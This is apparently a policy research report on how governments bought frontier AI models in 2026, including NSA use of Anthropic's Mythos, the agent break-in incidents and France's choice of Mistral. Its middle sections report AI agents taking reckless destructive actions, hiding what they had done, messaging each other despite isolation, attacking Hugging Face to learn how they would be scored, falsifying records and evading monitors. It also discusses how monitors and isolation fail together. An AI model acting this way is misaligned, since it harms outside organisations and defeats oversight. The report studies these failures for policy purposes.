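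In June, analysts in parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 as a result of the government's own export controls. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the Commerce Department had used the controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos that Anthropic had released widely. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone. One person told Defense One that the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions, but the official who had spoken to *The Economist*'s editor said that the agency's red teams no longer had Mythos at all.

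Access to Mythos returned in stages. *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reported on 27 June that selected organisations were regaining access. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 1 July that the Commerce Department would allow Anthropic to reactivate both models. The NSA's one known loss of access followed an order from the administration, whereas the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, had warned in March that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation.

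### The talks on wider federal access

The White House began looking for a way around the Pentagon's ban within weeks of Mythos's release. In April the federal chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia, told Cabinet officials that the Office of Management and Budget was preparing safeguards so agencies could use the model. Gizmodo's *White House Is Reportedly Ready to Drop Its Anthropic Beef* lists Defense among the departments he notified. Amodei then met the White House chief of staff and the Treasury secretary. By 29 April, according to a second Axios *Scoop* (2026), officials were drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the supply-chain designation.

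In Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, an unnamed administration official said, "All the intel agencies use Anthropic. Every agency except War wants to." The official explained that the Department of Energy worries about Chinese attacks on the electricity grid and doesn't care about Anthropic's limits on military use. The explanation is plausible, but the quoted claim is too sweeping. It comes from one person who was plainly annoyed with the Pentagon, part of which was apparently already using Mythos. A second official accused Anthropic of using "fear tactics" to win friends in government.

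Most agencies that wanted Mythos made little progress toward getting it. At the end of April, Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) described a "patchwork" of access that included the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute, but not the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. In June, agency technology chiefs complained to Nextgov/FCW that the White House cyber office had given them no guidance, and one source described a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic. Another source, in Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026), said that Mythos was "not some magical silver bullet", because an agency still has to check each flaw the model flags and decide what to do about it.

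CISA gained access to Mythos at about the same time. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) dates this to around 10 June, before the White House had set clear rules for using the model. In the latest public accounts, CISA was scanning government code for serious flaws by July (The News International, *Why the US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos*, 2026), and the NSA was experimenting with Mythos in August. There is no good evidence that most other civilian agencies had it by late 2026.

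The Pentagon publicly treated Mythos as a separate matter from Claude. Michael said in May that Anthropic would not be a Pentagon vendor but called Mythos a "national security moment", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CTO Says Anthropic Won’t Be DOD Vendor*.

### How the Mythos models behaved in tests

Anthropic published a good deal about the risks of Mythos Preview. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the model's system card, quotes the card's two main judgements, that Mythos Preview was the company's "best-aligned" model so far by a significant margin and that it probably also posed "the greatest alignment-related risk" of any model the company had released.

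A model that misbehaves less often can still pose more total risk if people let it do more. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, gives the failure rates on a test of destructive actions: 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. An agency that gave Opus 4.6 1,000 jobs like those in the test would expect about 82 failures. If it gave Mythos Preview 10,000 such jobs, it would expect about 80. Each failure can also do more damage when the model is more capable. Anthropic's staff had begun to give Mythos Preview more freedom and check on it less often, according to the passage of the card reproduced in *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*.

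In most of the failures, the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task. In rare cases, earlier versions also seemed to hide what they had done. Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the model was trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means and had no hidden goal of its own. In a separate risk report, Anthropic added that the model's skill at software and cybersecurity made it better at working around restrictions. Critics of outcome-based reinforcement learning predict very similar behavior.

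In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic rated the model's behaviour in this respect slightly worse than that of Mythos Preview and about level with that of Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and analyses of its internal workings suggested that it recognised these actions as transgressive while taking them. If so, clearer instructions may not be enough to prevent them. However, Mythos 5 had the best score yet on an outside test of resistance to prompt injection, which matters to an agency whose agents may read text written by an adversary.

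A buyer in April would have seen a model that was more capable than Opus 4.6 and much less likely to do something destructive in a given test. The move to Mythos 5 involved more of a trade-off, because the newer model behaved slightly worse, but the NSA may have upgraded without weighing such a small difference.

### Whether anyone offered a weaker cyber model

Barbaccia's April memo mentioned a "modified version" of Mythos, according to *White House Moves to Deploy Mythos Amid Legal Feud With Anthropic*. This could have meant a model that refuses some hacking requests, or just the usual model with better logging. CISA reportedly got full access to Mythos Preview, but it is unclear whether it was first offered the modified version and turned it down.

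OpenAI was also promoting GPT-5.4-Cyber to government offices while Anthropic's access talks dragged on. The product competed for the same work, and OpenAI did not present it as safer or less agentic. Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5, but it did so because of what users might do with Mythos, so Fable 5 was not a conservative tier either.

Some technology chiefs who could not get Mythos instead worked with industry to hear about vulnerabilities sooner, patch them faster and automate more of the repairs. They had little choice, but their approach suggests that not every office needed Mythos to defend its network.

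Brigadier General Reid Novotny, the chief AI officer of US Cyber Command, which Rudd also leads, told Axios that the command intended to test and deploy the strongest models available, regardless of politics and even if they came from China. The command was building systems that let operators swap one model for another. Novotny also said that it would "never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool".

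### How far capability outweighed policy

The NSA probably did not simply defy the ban by using Mythos. The Pentagon's removal order gave its offices until about the start of September to comply, and all the reported use came before then. But a phase-out is meant for systems that people already depend on, and the NSA was adopting a new model. The carve-outs suggest that someone approved this. If so, the agency got an exception to meet its needs rather than breaking a rule, though this still shows how much it wanted the model. The BBC reported in October that the US military had stopped using Anthropic's products, but it is unclear whether that included the NSA.

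The agency also had reason to obtain Mythos for testing, whether or not it preferred the model. The June executive order requires it to run classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and developers cannot opt out of them (Breaking Defense, 2026). Michael had already said in early May that the NSA and the Commerce Department were evaluating all frontier models, including Chinese ones, according to Stocktwits' *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’*. An evaluator needs weak models as well as strong ones, so Kosiba's wish for "all the models" is little evidence of which he would choose for operations. The custom applications that Anthropic's engineers reportedly built are better evidence, since a tester would need them less.

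Cyber defence is also an unusual task, because a model's value depends on how good the attacker's model is. Suppose a network has 100 exploitable flaws, and an attacker's model can find 90 of them while the defender's can find 60. Even if the defender repairs everything its model finds, the attacker will still have at least 30 flaws to exploit. An intelligence analyst, by contrast, can usually still use a slightly worse summary. An agency could therefore insist on the strongest model for defending its networks but accept a conservative one for reading reports.

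The NSA has to translate, sort and summarise the many messages it intercepts, and Mythos's ability to find software flaws would be little help with that work. The models it uses for these tasks are not public. If the NSA chose Mythos for them too, when a less agentic model was available, that would be much stronger evidence that it generally prefers more capable models.

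## Buying after AI agents broke into outside systems

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. This gave any government willing to accept a weaker but safer model a strong reason to ask for one. But over the next five months, no US agency is known to have paused a purchase, returned to an older model for safety or asked for a less agentic version. The White House asked the companies for more testing and auditing, and agencies kept getting the companies' newest agents.

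### The break-ins

OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents had managed to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the test would score them. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a fourth in September. In its September assessment, Anthropic explained that a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet during hacking exercises, although the instructions said it had no access. The company also blamed the models, saying they had pursued their tasks recklessly and explained away evidence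 that their targets were real. Fortune (2026) reported a similar incident at Meta in early August, and The Indian Express reported one at Google in September.

### What the break-ins can test

The summer's break-ins allow a rough natural experiment comparing government purchases before and after, because they changed what buyers knew while the products on sale stayed much the same. Researchers such as Bengio had long warned that agents might pursue a goal by unacceptable means, and now agents from the government's own suppliers had done so.

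Even without a conservative tier to buy, agencies could have paused a purchase, withdrawn the agents' tools, returned to an older model, or at least asked for something less agentic. The experiment can therefore reveal some demand for caution that the 2025 contracts could not.

Purchases after the break-ins are an imperfect test of how the news affected buyers, because there is no comparison group that never heard it and other things changed in the same months. Models as good at hacking as Mythos were spreading, which made a strong defensive model more valuable just as agents began to look more dangerous. Five months is also a short time in government purchasing. OpenAI's work on ChatGPT Mil began in February, so its launch at the end of August shows only that the Pentagon did not stop the project.

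### The purchases that followed

On 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, its GPT-5.6 models became available for government work. Kelley (2026) noted in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that one of them had taken part in the attack, and METR identifies GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models in the experiments that led to it. Agencies got the models through ChatGPT Enterprise, which already had security authorisation. It is not clear how many offices switched to them, or whether any official reviewed the authorisation after the attack.

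The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to its GenAI.mil portal on 31 August, five days after METR published its report. An official told DefenseScoop that the department was moving "at wartime speed" to deploy capabilities "faster than our adversaries can adapt". The Pentagon's article on the launches, by Lopez, lists productivity gains and says staff can now get a second and third opinion, but it does not mention the break-ins.

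*U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, quotes an unnamed official as saying that the Pentagon had recently integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release. That would be well within Hegseth's 30-day target. The official did not say which system received the model, and the integration may have happened before the break-ins became public.

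The civilian deals are better evidence because officials negotiated some of them after the disclosures. GSA renewed its deals with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google between September and November, and all three companies had disclosed break-ins before the last renewal. OpenAI's deal has no minimum purchase, so agencies can still stop buying at little cost, but no announcement about these deals suggests that GSA asked for a milder model.

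In mid-July, the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September, but within a month it told them to wait. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the new guidance could change again depending on the outcome of Anthropic's lawsuits. The litigation probably explains the delay, but the Air Force did not use the break-ins as a reason to speed up the removal.

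### Safety measures that buyers could not read

When OpenAI disclosed its incident, the White House said Trump's top technology adviser was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). On 4 August, officials met the leading developers to discuss a framework for reviewing models before release. Trump had ordered the framework on 2 June, before any of the disclosures, although SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) presents the meeting as following the incidents. The incidents may still have influenced the final text. Gioino's *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic submitted edits to a draft in late July.

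The administration announced that it had finished the framework but did not publish it. According to Semafor, the framework asks developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. Officials reportedly told the companies that the reviews would check whether anyone could use a model to make biological weapons, or to break into classified systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. A model could pass such a review and still tend to exceed its instructions. The review also exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify.

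The AI Now Institute wrote that only the participating companies would see the details, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* shows that the framework was still secret in September. This secrecy is a problem for purchasing as well as public trust, because an office that can't see the test results must rely mostly on what the sellers publish. The review could help buyers if the testers shared their findings within the government, but nobody has announced that they do.

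It was also somewhat unclear who would do the testing. According to a CNN report carried by KQ2, the White House told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to step back and stop communicating with the public, while some officials wanted to route tests through the National Security Agency. By November, the centre's staff were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

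### The complaint about an ad hoc approach

Before the August meeting, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators criticized the administration's "unfocused, ad hoc approach" in a letter. They cited the export-control order that had taken Anthropic's newest models offline in June, and a request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. They asked which agencies decide that a model is a security risk, what standards and legal authority they use, and what a company can do about it.

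The senators mainly worried that American models had become unreliable to buy. They argued that customers will turn to Chinese models if Washington can withdraw an American one with little notice. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, agreed that the unpredictability does harm but told Gioino that price matters more. None of these critics proposed that the government buy less agentic models.

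Other lawmakers wanted more control over developers. The AI Kill Switch Act would let federal authorities halt a model. A bipartisan proposal from six House members would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed in August to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, a broader AI bill. These proposals address how companies build, test and contain models, not what agencies should buy.

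Administration officials told CNN that their approach suits a technology that affects so many industries. A White House official said the administration was consulting "many more" companies than the three that edited the draft. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president later praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. This defence of voluntary rules is coherent, since a voluntary scheme is easier to change as the technology changes, but it leaves the senators' questions about standards and legal authority unanswered.

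The companies, at least, seem to have thought that sales were at risk. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in early August that they were pitching ideas to keep federal contracts coming. That would have been an especially good time for a developer to offer a less agentic model, but no such offer has become public.

### The accord and its deadlines

The government soon learned that its own systems were among the agents' targets. On 28 September, DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, reported that OpenAI's agents had reached data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Former officials had warned in August that something like this might happen, according to *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (DiMolfetta, 2026).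 They thought old systems, contractors and the agencies' own use of AI could all give agents a way in.

The next day, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

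On 3 December, company leaders and the heads of Trump's AI task force set dates for four of the accord's central goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

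The accord's four goals apply to the developer and not to its product, so a company can meet all of them and sell the Pentagon the same agent as before. The auditors could still influence purchasing if they measured how often each model takes unauthorised actions and gave agencies the figures. But if they report only to the companies, buyers will learn little more than that an audit took place.

Heidy Khlaaf, who had objected to companies forecasting their own models' risks, told The Intercept that the break-ins made her question whether the developers were fit to help build the guardrails. Using outside auditors partly addresses her objection, but how much depends on who chooses and pays them.

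### No known retreat

Some events look like a retreat from agents until one checks the reasons for them.

| Possible reaction | Closest US example | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a purchase | None known | |
| Narrow what agents may do | ChatGPT Mil opened with chat and file tools | A staged launch, with more features promised |
| Return to an older model | ChatGPT Mil opened with GPT-5.4 although GPT-5.6 was out | Slow approval, with an upgrade expected soon |
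| Ask for a less agentic version | None known | |

The request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners restricted who could use the model but did not change how it behaved. The request presumably came before the general release on 9 July, and therefore before the attack on Hugging Face.

An agency could have done any of these things in secret. A classified office that withdrew an agent's tools in August would have no reason to announce it. A large policy change would be harder to hide, because contractors and hundreds of thousands of users would notice. The US government therefore very likely did not turn away from agents in general.

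### Why the buyers carried on

Officials may have judged the risk manageable, and Anthropic's assessment gave them some reason to. The models had been told to hack something and were running without the safeguards in Anthropic's commercial products. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to break into outside systems in ordinary use, which would include most of what staff do on GenAI.mil.

This reassurance is much weaker for the NSA, which uses Mythos to look for weaknesses in networks, a job similar to the exercises that went wrong. The UK government's AI Security Institute also reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). No US buyer has published an assessment of the incidents, so it is hard to tell whether buyers considered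 them carefully or took little interest. The Philadelphia Inquirer observed in mid-August that Trump had voiced no concern about agents breaking out.

Rivalry with China is the reason officials give most readily. After more than 1,300 AI workers called for slower development, people inside the administration answered, "What about China?" They believed the United States was about six months ahead and feared losing that lead. A recently departed official said giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

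I think rivalry explains why nobody paused, but it explains less about the smaller steps. The United States would not lose its lead if an office that writes procurement summaries used a less agentic model. Rivalry would rule out buying that model only if officials treated all AI use as part of the race, which Hegseth's January memorandum comes close to doing.

The government appears to be relying on isolation and monitoring. It tested the environment around ChatGPT Mil, Trump's June memorandum requires that people be able to monitor and correct the AI they use, and the accord is largely about controls. Anthropic also believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

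The same incidents show how these safeguards can fail. Anthropic found that its newest live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably catch this behaviour. But monitors that review the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they would also have accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. OpenAI's agents did extensive research on altering their own records. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

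A buyer who counts safeguards without checking whether they fail together can easily be too confident. Suppose an agent attempts something unauthorised in one job out of 1,000, isolation contains 99% of these attempts, and monitors catch 90% of the rest. If the two safeguards fail independently, about one job in a million does damage. If every attempt that escapes isolation also evades the monitors, the figure is one in 100,000.

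Monitoring also requires staff. An IT official at the Agriculture Department said in October that staff cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency with too few staff to monitor a model has more reason than most to want one that needs less monitoring.

The lack of a safer model on the market probably explains much of why agencies did not roll back to older ones. Going back would not clearly have helped, since Claude Opus 4.7 and an early version of Opus 4.6 were among the models that broke into real systems. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. On these figures, a cautious buyer of Anthropic's models should have upgraded. The lack of rollbacks is therefore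 weak evidence of whether agencies would give up capability for safety.

Officials could still have asked for a model trained with less outcome-based reinforcement learning, but the evidence did not clearly support this. METR's findings support critics of this training, since the agents put enormous effort into fooling the system that scored them. Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and the problem did not grow during reinforcement learning. It shrank when that training included more exercises designed to teach good behaviour. An official who read both reports might reasonably have concluded that developers should improve the reinforcement learning rather than remove it.

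## Cases in which governments took a less capable model

France is the best evidence that a buyer will accept a weaker model even when the stakes are high. Its armed forces chose the French developer Mistral AI while American companies were selling much more capable models, and its government later ruled out OpenAI, even for finding flaws in state computer systems. Parts of the US military also used tools that were probably weaker than the best commercial models. These buyers wanted control, security or quick access, and none is publicly known to have worried about what a stronger model might do on its own.

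### France's choice of Mistral

France's armed forces ministry awarded Mistral a three-year framework agreement on 16 December 2025. According to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*, the agreement covers models, assistants, document tools and custom agents, and the ministry has not disclosed its value. Marchandon (2026), in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*, reported that the Atomic Energy Commission can also use the agreement. The commission designs France's nuclear warheads, which makes it a high-stakes user like Los Alamos, but nobody has said that its weapons scientists use Mistral's models.

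France's supplier, Mistral, had models that scored about half as much as the leading model on the Intelligence Index, which a testing company compiles from ten benchmarks. GPT-5.2 led the index with 51 points in January 2026, the month France announced the agreement. In later figures that OKX reposted, apparently from the same version of the index, Mistral's Magistral Medium 1.2 scored 27 and Mistral Large 3 scored 23.

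Mistral has not caught up since. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported the release on 29 October of Mistral Large 4, a model with advanced coding and cyber-defence abilities. At about that time, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, a newer version of the index, scored Mistral Large 4 at 26 points and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 59.

Cost does not explain the choice either, at least at that autumn's public prices. Mistral Large 4 cost $2.06 per task on the leaderboard, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, on a medium setting, scored 46 and cost $0.36. France may have negotiated a lower price, but it would need a discount of about 83% to match GPT-6.1 Sol's.

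When the ministry signed an earlier cooperation agreement with Mistral, it gave leadership and "technological sovereignty" as its aims (Ministère des Armées, *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche*, 2025). Mistral said in January 2026 that its products would run on France's own infrastructure, giving the ministry full control over critical data. Officials did not say they were giving anything up. They called Mistral one of the world's leaders in generative AI, so they may have underestimated how far behind it was.

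Mistral's models were weaker agents, but the ministry does not seem to have wanted them for that reason. Design for Online's *Mistral Large 3* lists the model's score on a set of hard command-line tasks as 15.9%. The model was also weak at most other things, including mathematics. Mistral AI also sells remote coding agents and a chat mode for complex tasks, so it was not avoiding agent products.

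The ministry was probably not wary of AI acting on its own, because it was pursuing autonomy in other projects. Its joint research with Mistral includes robotics and automation, and on the day it signed the 2025 agreement it launched a programme to develop autonomous robots that move in packs. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) describes Arcadia, a command-and-control project involving Mistral that failed to win European funding because it was considered too French.

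### Control matters more after a cut-off

In June 2026 a US government order took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, giving France a concrete reason to worry about depending on American models. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* describes the order as apparently the first export control on specific AI models. Four days later Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu, who had been armed forces minister when the ministry signed with Mistral, said France must not "depend on the goodwill of certain partners" that could cut off its access.

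Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* (2026) reported that France had announced €655 million of public investment in AI. The government would give one million civil servants an assistant built on Mistral's models, for about €700,000, or 70 cents each. *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026) reported that the government was barring civil servants from tools such as ChatGPT to protect sensitive data.

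Civil servants themselves were less willing to accept weak tools. *Perception des agents publics sur l'arrivée de l'IA au travail* (2026), an April survey by DITP, the French government's office for public-service reform, listed poor performance and quality first among the main obstacles to using AI. It also found that 55% of respondents used tools outside the official framework, some presumably because they wanted a better model than the approved one.

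Still, the approved assistant seems to have been good enough for much of their work. DITP (2026) reported that 75% of testers in the economic, finance and justice ministries found it useful for their jobs, and 56% said it led them to use foreign tools such as ChatGPT less. The trial used Mistral Medium, according to the Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025). Mistral Medium 3.5, which may be newer than the version in the trial, scored only 5 points in Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* in November 2026.

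A model with a score that low can still be useful because most of the index's nine tests now measure agent work, such as operating a computer's command line or fixing software. A clerk who wants a letter summarised needs little of this. An office that only needs answers therefore gives up less than the index suggests, and the same would be true of an office using a conservative tier.

France then applied its preference to cybersecurity, where using a weaker model could have serious consequences. After hackers stole data on 678,000 people and organisations from the tax administration, the minister David Amiel said on 18 August that the state would use AI to look for flaws in its systems and would rely on "sovereign" suppliers such as Mistral. Brandsit's *France is focusing on sovereignty and domestic artificial intelligence* reports that Amiel explicitly excluded OpenAI.

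France's choice comes close to passing the choice-set test, since the government knew about OpenAI and rejected it by name. An attacker with a stronger model may find flaws that Mistral's model misses, and this danger apparently led the NSA to want Mythos. But Amiel did not say how many more flaws he expected OpenAI's models to find, so it is unclear how much security France knowingly gave up.

### Britain's reliance on American developers

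Britain worked more closely with the American companies. Its technology ministry signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI that July, both about using the companies' models in public services. The OpenAI document also mentioned defence and security. Neither memorandum committed Britain to buy anything, but British intelligence agencies later got access to Mythos through the AI Security Institute.

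Britain has no independent developer comparable to France's Mistral. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Britain's arrangements therefore don't show that it would have turned down a weaker British model.

Britain could get stronger models than France was buying, but it risked losing access to them because the June order made no exception for allies. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) was astonished that Washington would ban "Britain (and every other non-American on Earth)" from the best American models. The French ministry's models ran on French computers, so they would have kept working through a similar order against a foreign supplier.

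### Open weights on American classified networks

The US government also wants to avoid depending on a supplier's goodwill. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI among the seven companies that signed the May 2026 agreements for classified networks. Both offer open-weight models, which customers can download and run themselves.

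An agency that uses a hosted model sends its text to the supplier's computers, and the supplier can change the model, add filters or stop the service. If the agency holds the weights, it has the complete model on its own machines and can keep using it even if the supplier goes bankrupt, changes its policy or falls out with the government. This largely addresses the concern the Pentagon raised about Anthropic, at least for the version the agency already has.

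Holding the weights also allows tests that can't be done through a chat window. Researchers can measure what happens inside the model as it works, or train a copy on new examples to see whether hidden behaviour appears. But nobody can reliably read a model's aims from billions of numbers, and the weights alone don't show how much reinforcement learning was used to train it.

The agency can also freeze the model, so that its test results continue to apply. Good evidence that a model does something unauthorised in fewer than one job in 10,000 requires about 30,000 trial jobs without an incident. If the supplier updates the model every month, the agency has to repeat the trials for each version, which adds up to 360,000 jobs a year. With a frozen model it runs them once, although it should test again when the model's tools or tasks change. But a frozen model falls further behind newer ones each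 month, and attackers have more time to learn how to trick it.

TechSpot quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that safety and security are "frankly enhanced with open-source". He has a commercial interest in selling models and chips, but the points about inspection and control are sound. One drawback he did not mention there is that anyone who holds the weights can also train the model to stop refusing requests.

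Nvidia's models were much less capable than the leading models. Its best Nemotron model on the October leaderboard scored 14, against 59 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Which version the Pentagon received is not public, and the gap may have been different in May. Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments* argues that a strong open model can match the frontier if it has a good "harness", the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. That may be true of some narrow jobs.

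Nvidia designed Nemotron to support agents that carry out multi-step tasks, so the Pentagon was not buying it to get a less agentic model. The Pentagon also gave up very little, because it signed with OpenAI and Google on the same day. The Nvidia agreement would be evidence of accepting lower capability only if an office had chosen Nemotron for a job when one of the stronger models was available on its network, and no office is publicly known to have done so.

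Nobody could measure Reflection's capability gap because the company had not yet released a frontier model. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported the lack of a release three weeks after the Pentagon deal, along with a second agreement, this one to supply the Energy Department. The department could customise Reflection's models with its own data, and the company would become the "foundational intelligence layer" for 17 national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Livermore.

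These two buyers chose Reflection for what it might supply later, and the company plans to catch up. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reported that Reflection would pay $150 million a month for computing power from July 2026 through 2029, or about $6.3 billion over 42 months. That is far more than a company would need to spend to offer a modest model.

### Chatbots the US military ran itself

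In June 2024 the Air Force gave its staff a chatbot called NIPRGPT because the large commercial products were still waiting for security approval. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed it, called it a "critical bridge" and expected "more powerful tools" to follow. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT* adds that leaders wanted to keep sensitive data out of unapproved systems. More than 80,000 airmen and guardians tried it within three months, and 700,000 people across the Pentagon eventually used it.

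It is unclear how much weaker NIPRGPT was than commercial products. The Air Force never disclosed which models NIPRGPT used, but they reportedly included customised versions of Gemini and Claude. Some users thought it could do more than the early GenAI.mil portal. Like nearly all the commercial alternatives in June 2024, it was a chatbot rather than an agent.

The Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks in April 2025 over cybersecurity and data handling, and some AI companies complained that the Air Force was wasting money on its own system. The Air Force had planned to close NIPRGPT in 2026, but after GenAI.mil opened, it gave users three weeks' notice and closed the system on 31 December 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*. It gave users no tool for moving their work and acknowledged in a memo that GenAI.mil might not meet every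 need. The short notice suggests that the Air Force was not attached to the older system's limits.

The Army's CamoGPT lasted longer. Its AI Integration Center began building a prototype in 2024, and DefenseScoop (2026) reported thousands of daily users by January 2026. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence*, the team had three service members and five contractors. They hosted open models from companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral and trained none of their own. Aidan Doyle, a data engineer on the team, wanted an Army-specific model because it would be better at acronyms and doctrine.

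CamoGPT could handle secret data, which GenAI.mil could not. SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* reports that CamoGPT had no access to the web and that the Army intended to keep it when GenAI.mil arrived. One defence official thought CamoGPT offered more security and more applications than GenAI.mil's first products.

The Army has not published which model versions it hosted on CamoGPT, so no dated score can be compared with those of the leading models. CamoGPT's isolation limited what it could do, but the Army described it as more than a chatbot and does not seem to have kept it because it was less agentic. Many soldiers on the secret network probably had no commercial model to use instead, so their use of CamoGPT is weak evidence of which they would have preferred.

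### Reasons for accepting less

| Reason | Clearest case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | French purchases from Mistral | Strong: ministers gave this reason repeatedly and excluded OpenAI by name |
| Security | CamoGPT on the secret network | Fairly strong, but many users may have had no alternative |
| Cost | None clear | Mistral Large 4 cost more per task than some stronger American models |
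| Speed of approval | NIPRGPT | Strong: the Air Force called it a bridge and closed it once GenAI.mil opened |
| Caution about the model's own behaviour | None known | Officials did not give this reason for any of these choices |

Several reasons could apply to the same purchase. France cares about data security as well as sovereignty, and the Air Force wanted a solution that was both quick and safe. But a buyer with any of these motives would take a more capable agent if it came with the same control or approval.

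Los Alamos came closest to showing caution about a model's behaviour with Terrier, its search tool for old weapons documents. The laboratory restricted what the tool could return, but it is not known to have chosen a weaker model for that purpose.

*Army Recognition* expects the French Army to use Mistral's products mainly for staff work, such as translating manuals and preparing briefings, and not for "automating lethal action". That would be a cautious use, but the magazine is inferring it, and the ministry has bought access to custom agents.

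### Whether control could sell a conservative tier

Mistral has shown that a company can sell a weaker model by offering control. Szczepanski (2026) argues in *Mistral AI* that the company has turned its relative lack of power into a commercial advantage by concentrating on local deployment, integration and control over data. The Pentagon also put control first when it gave up Claude, even though Federal News Network reported that people across the federal government widely considered Anthropic's tools superior.

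The loss of capability might not rule out a conservative tier. Mistral Large 4's score was 44% of the leading model's. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with command-line tasks, a model with only supervised training completed about 77% as many tasks as the version trained with reinforcement learning. The figures come from different tests, and the experiment may understate the loss because its starting model might already have had some reinforcement learning. Still, they make it plausible that a conservative model from a leading developer would be no weaker than what France already buys.

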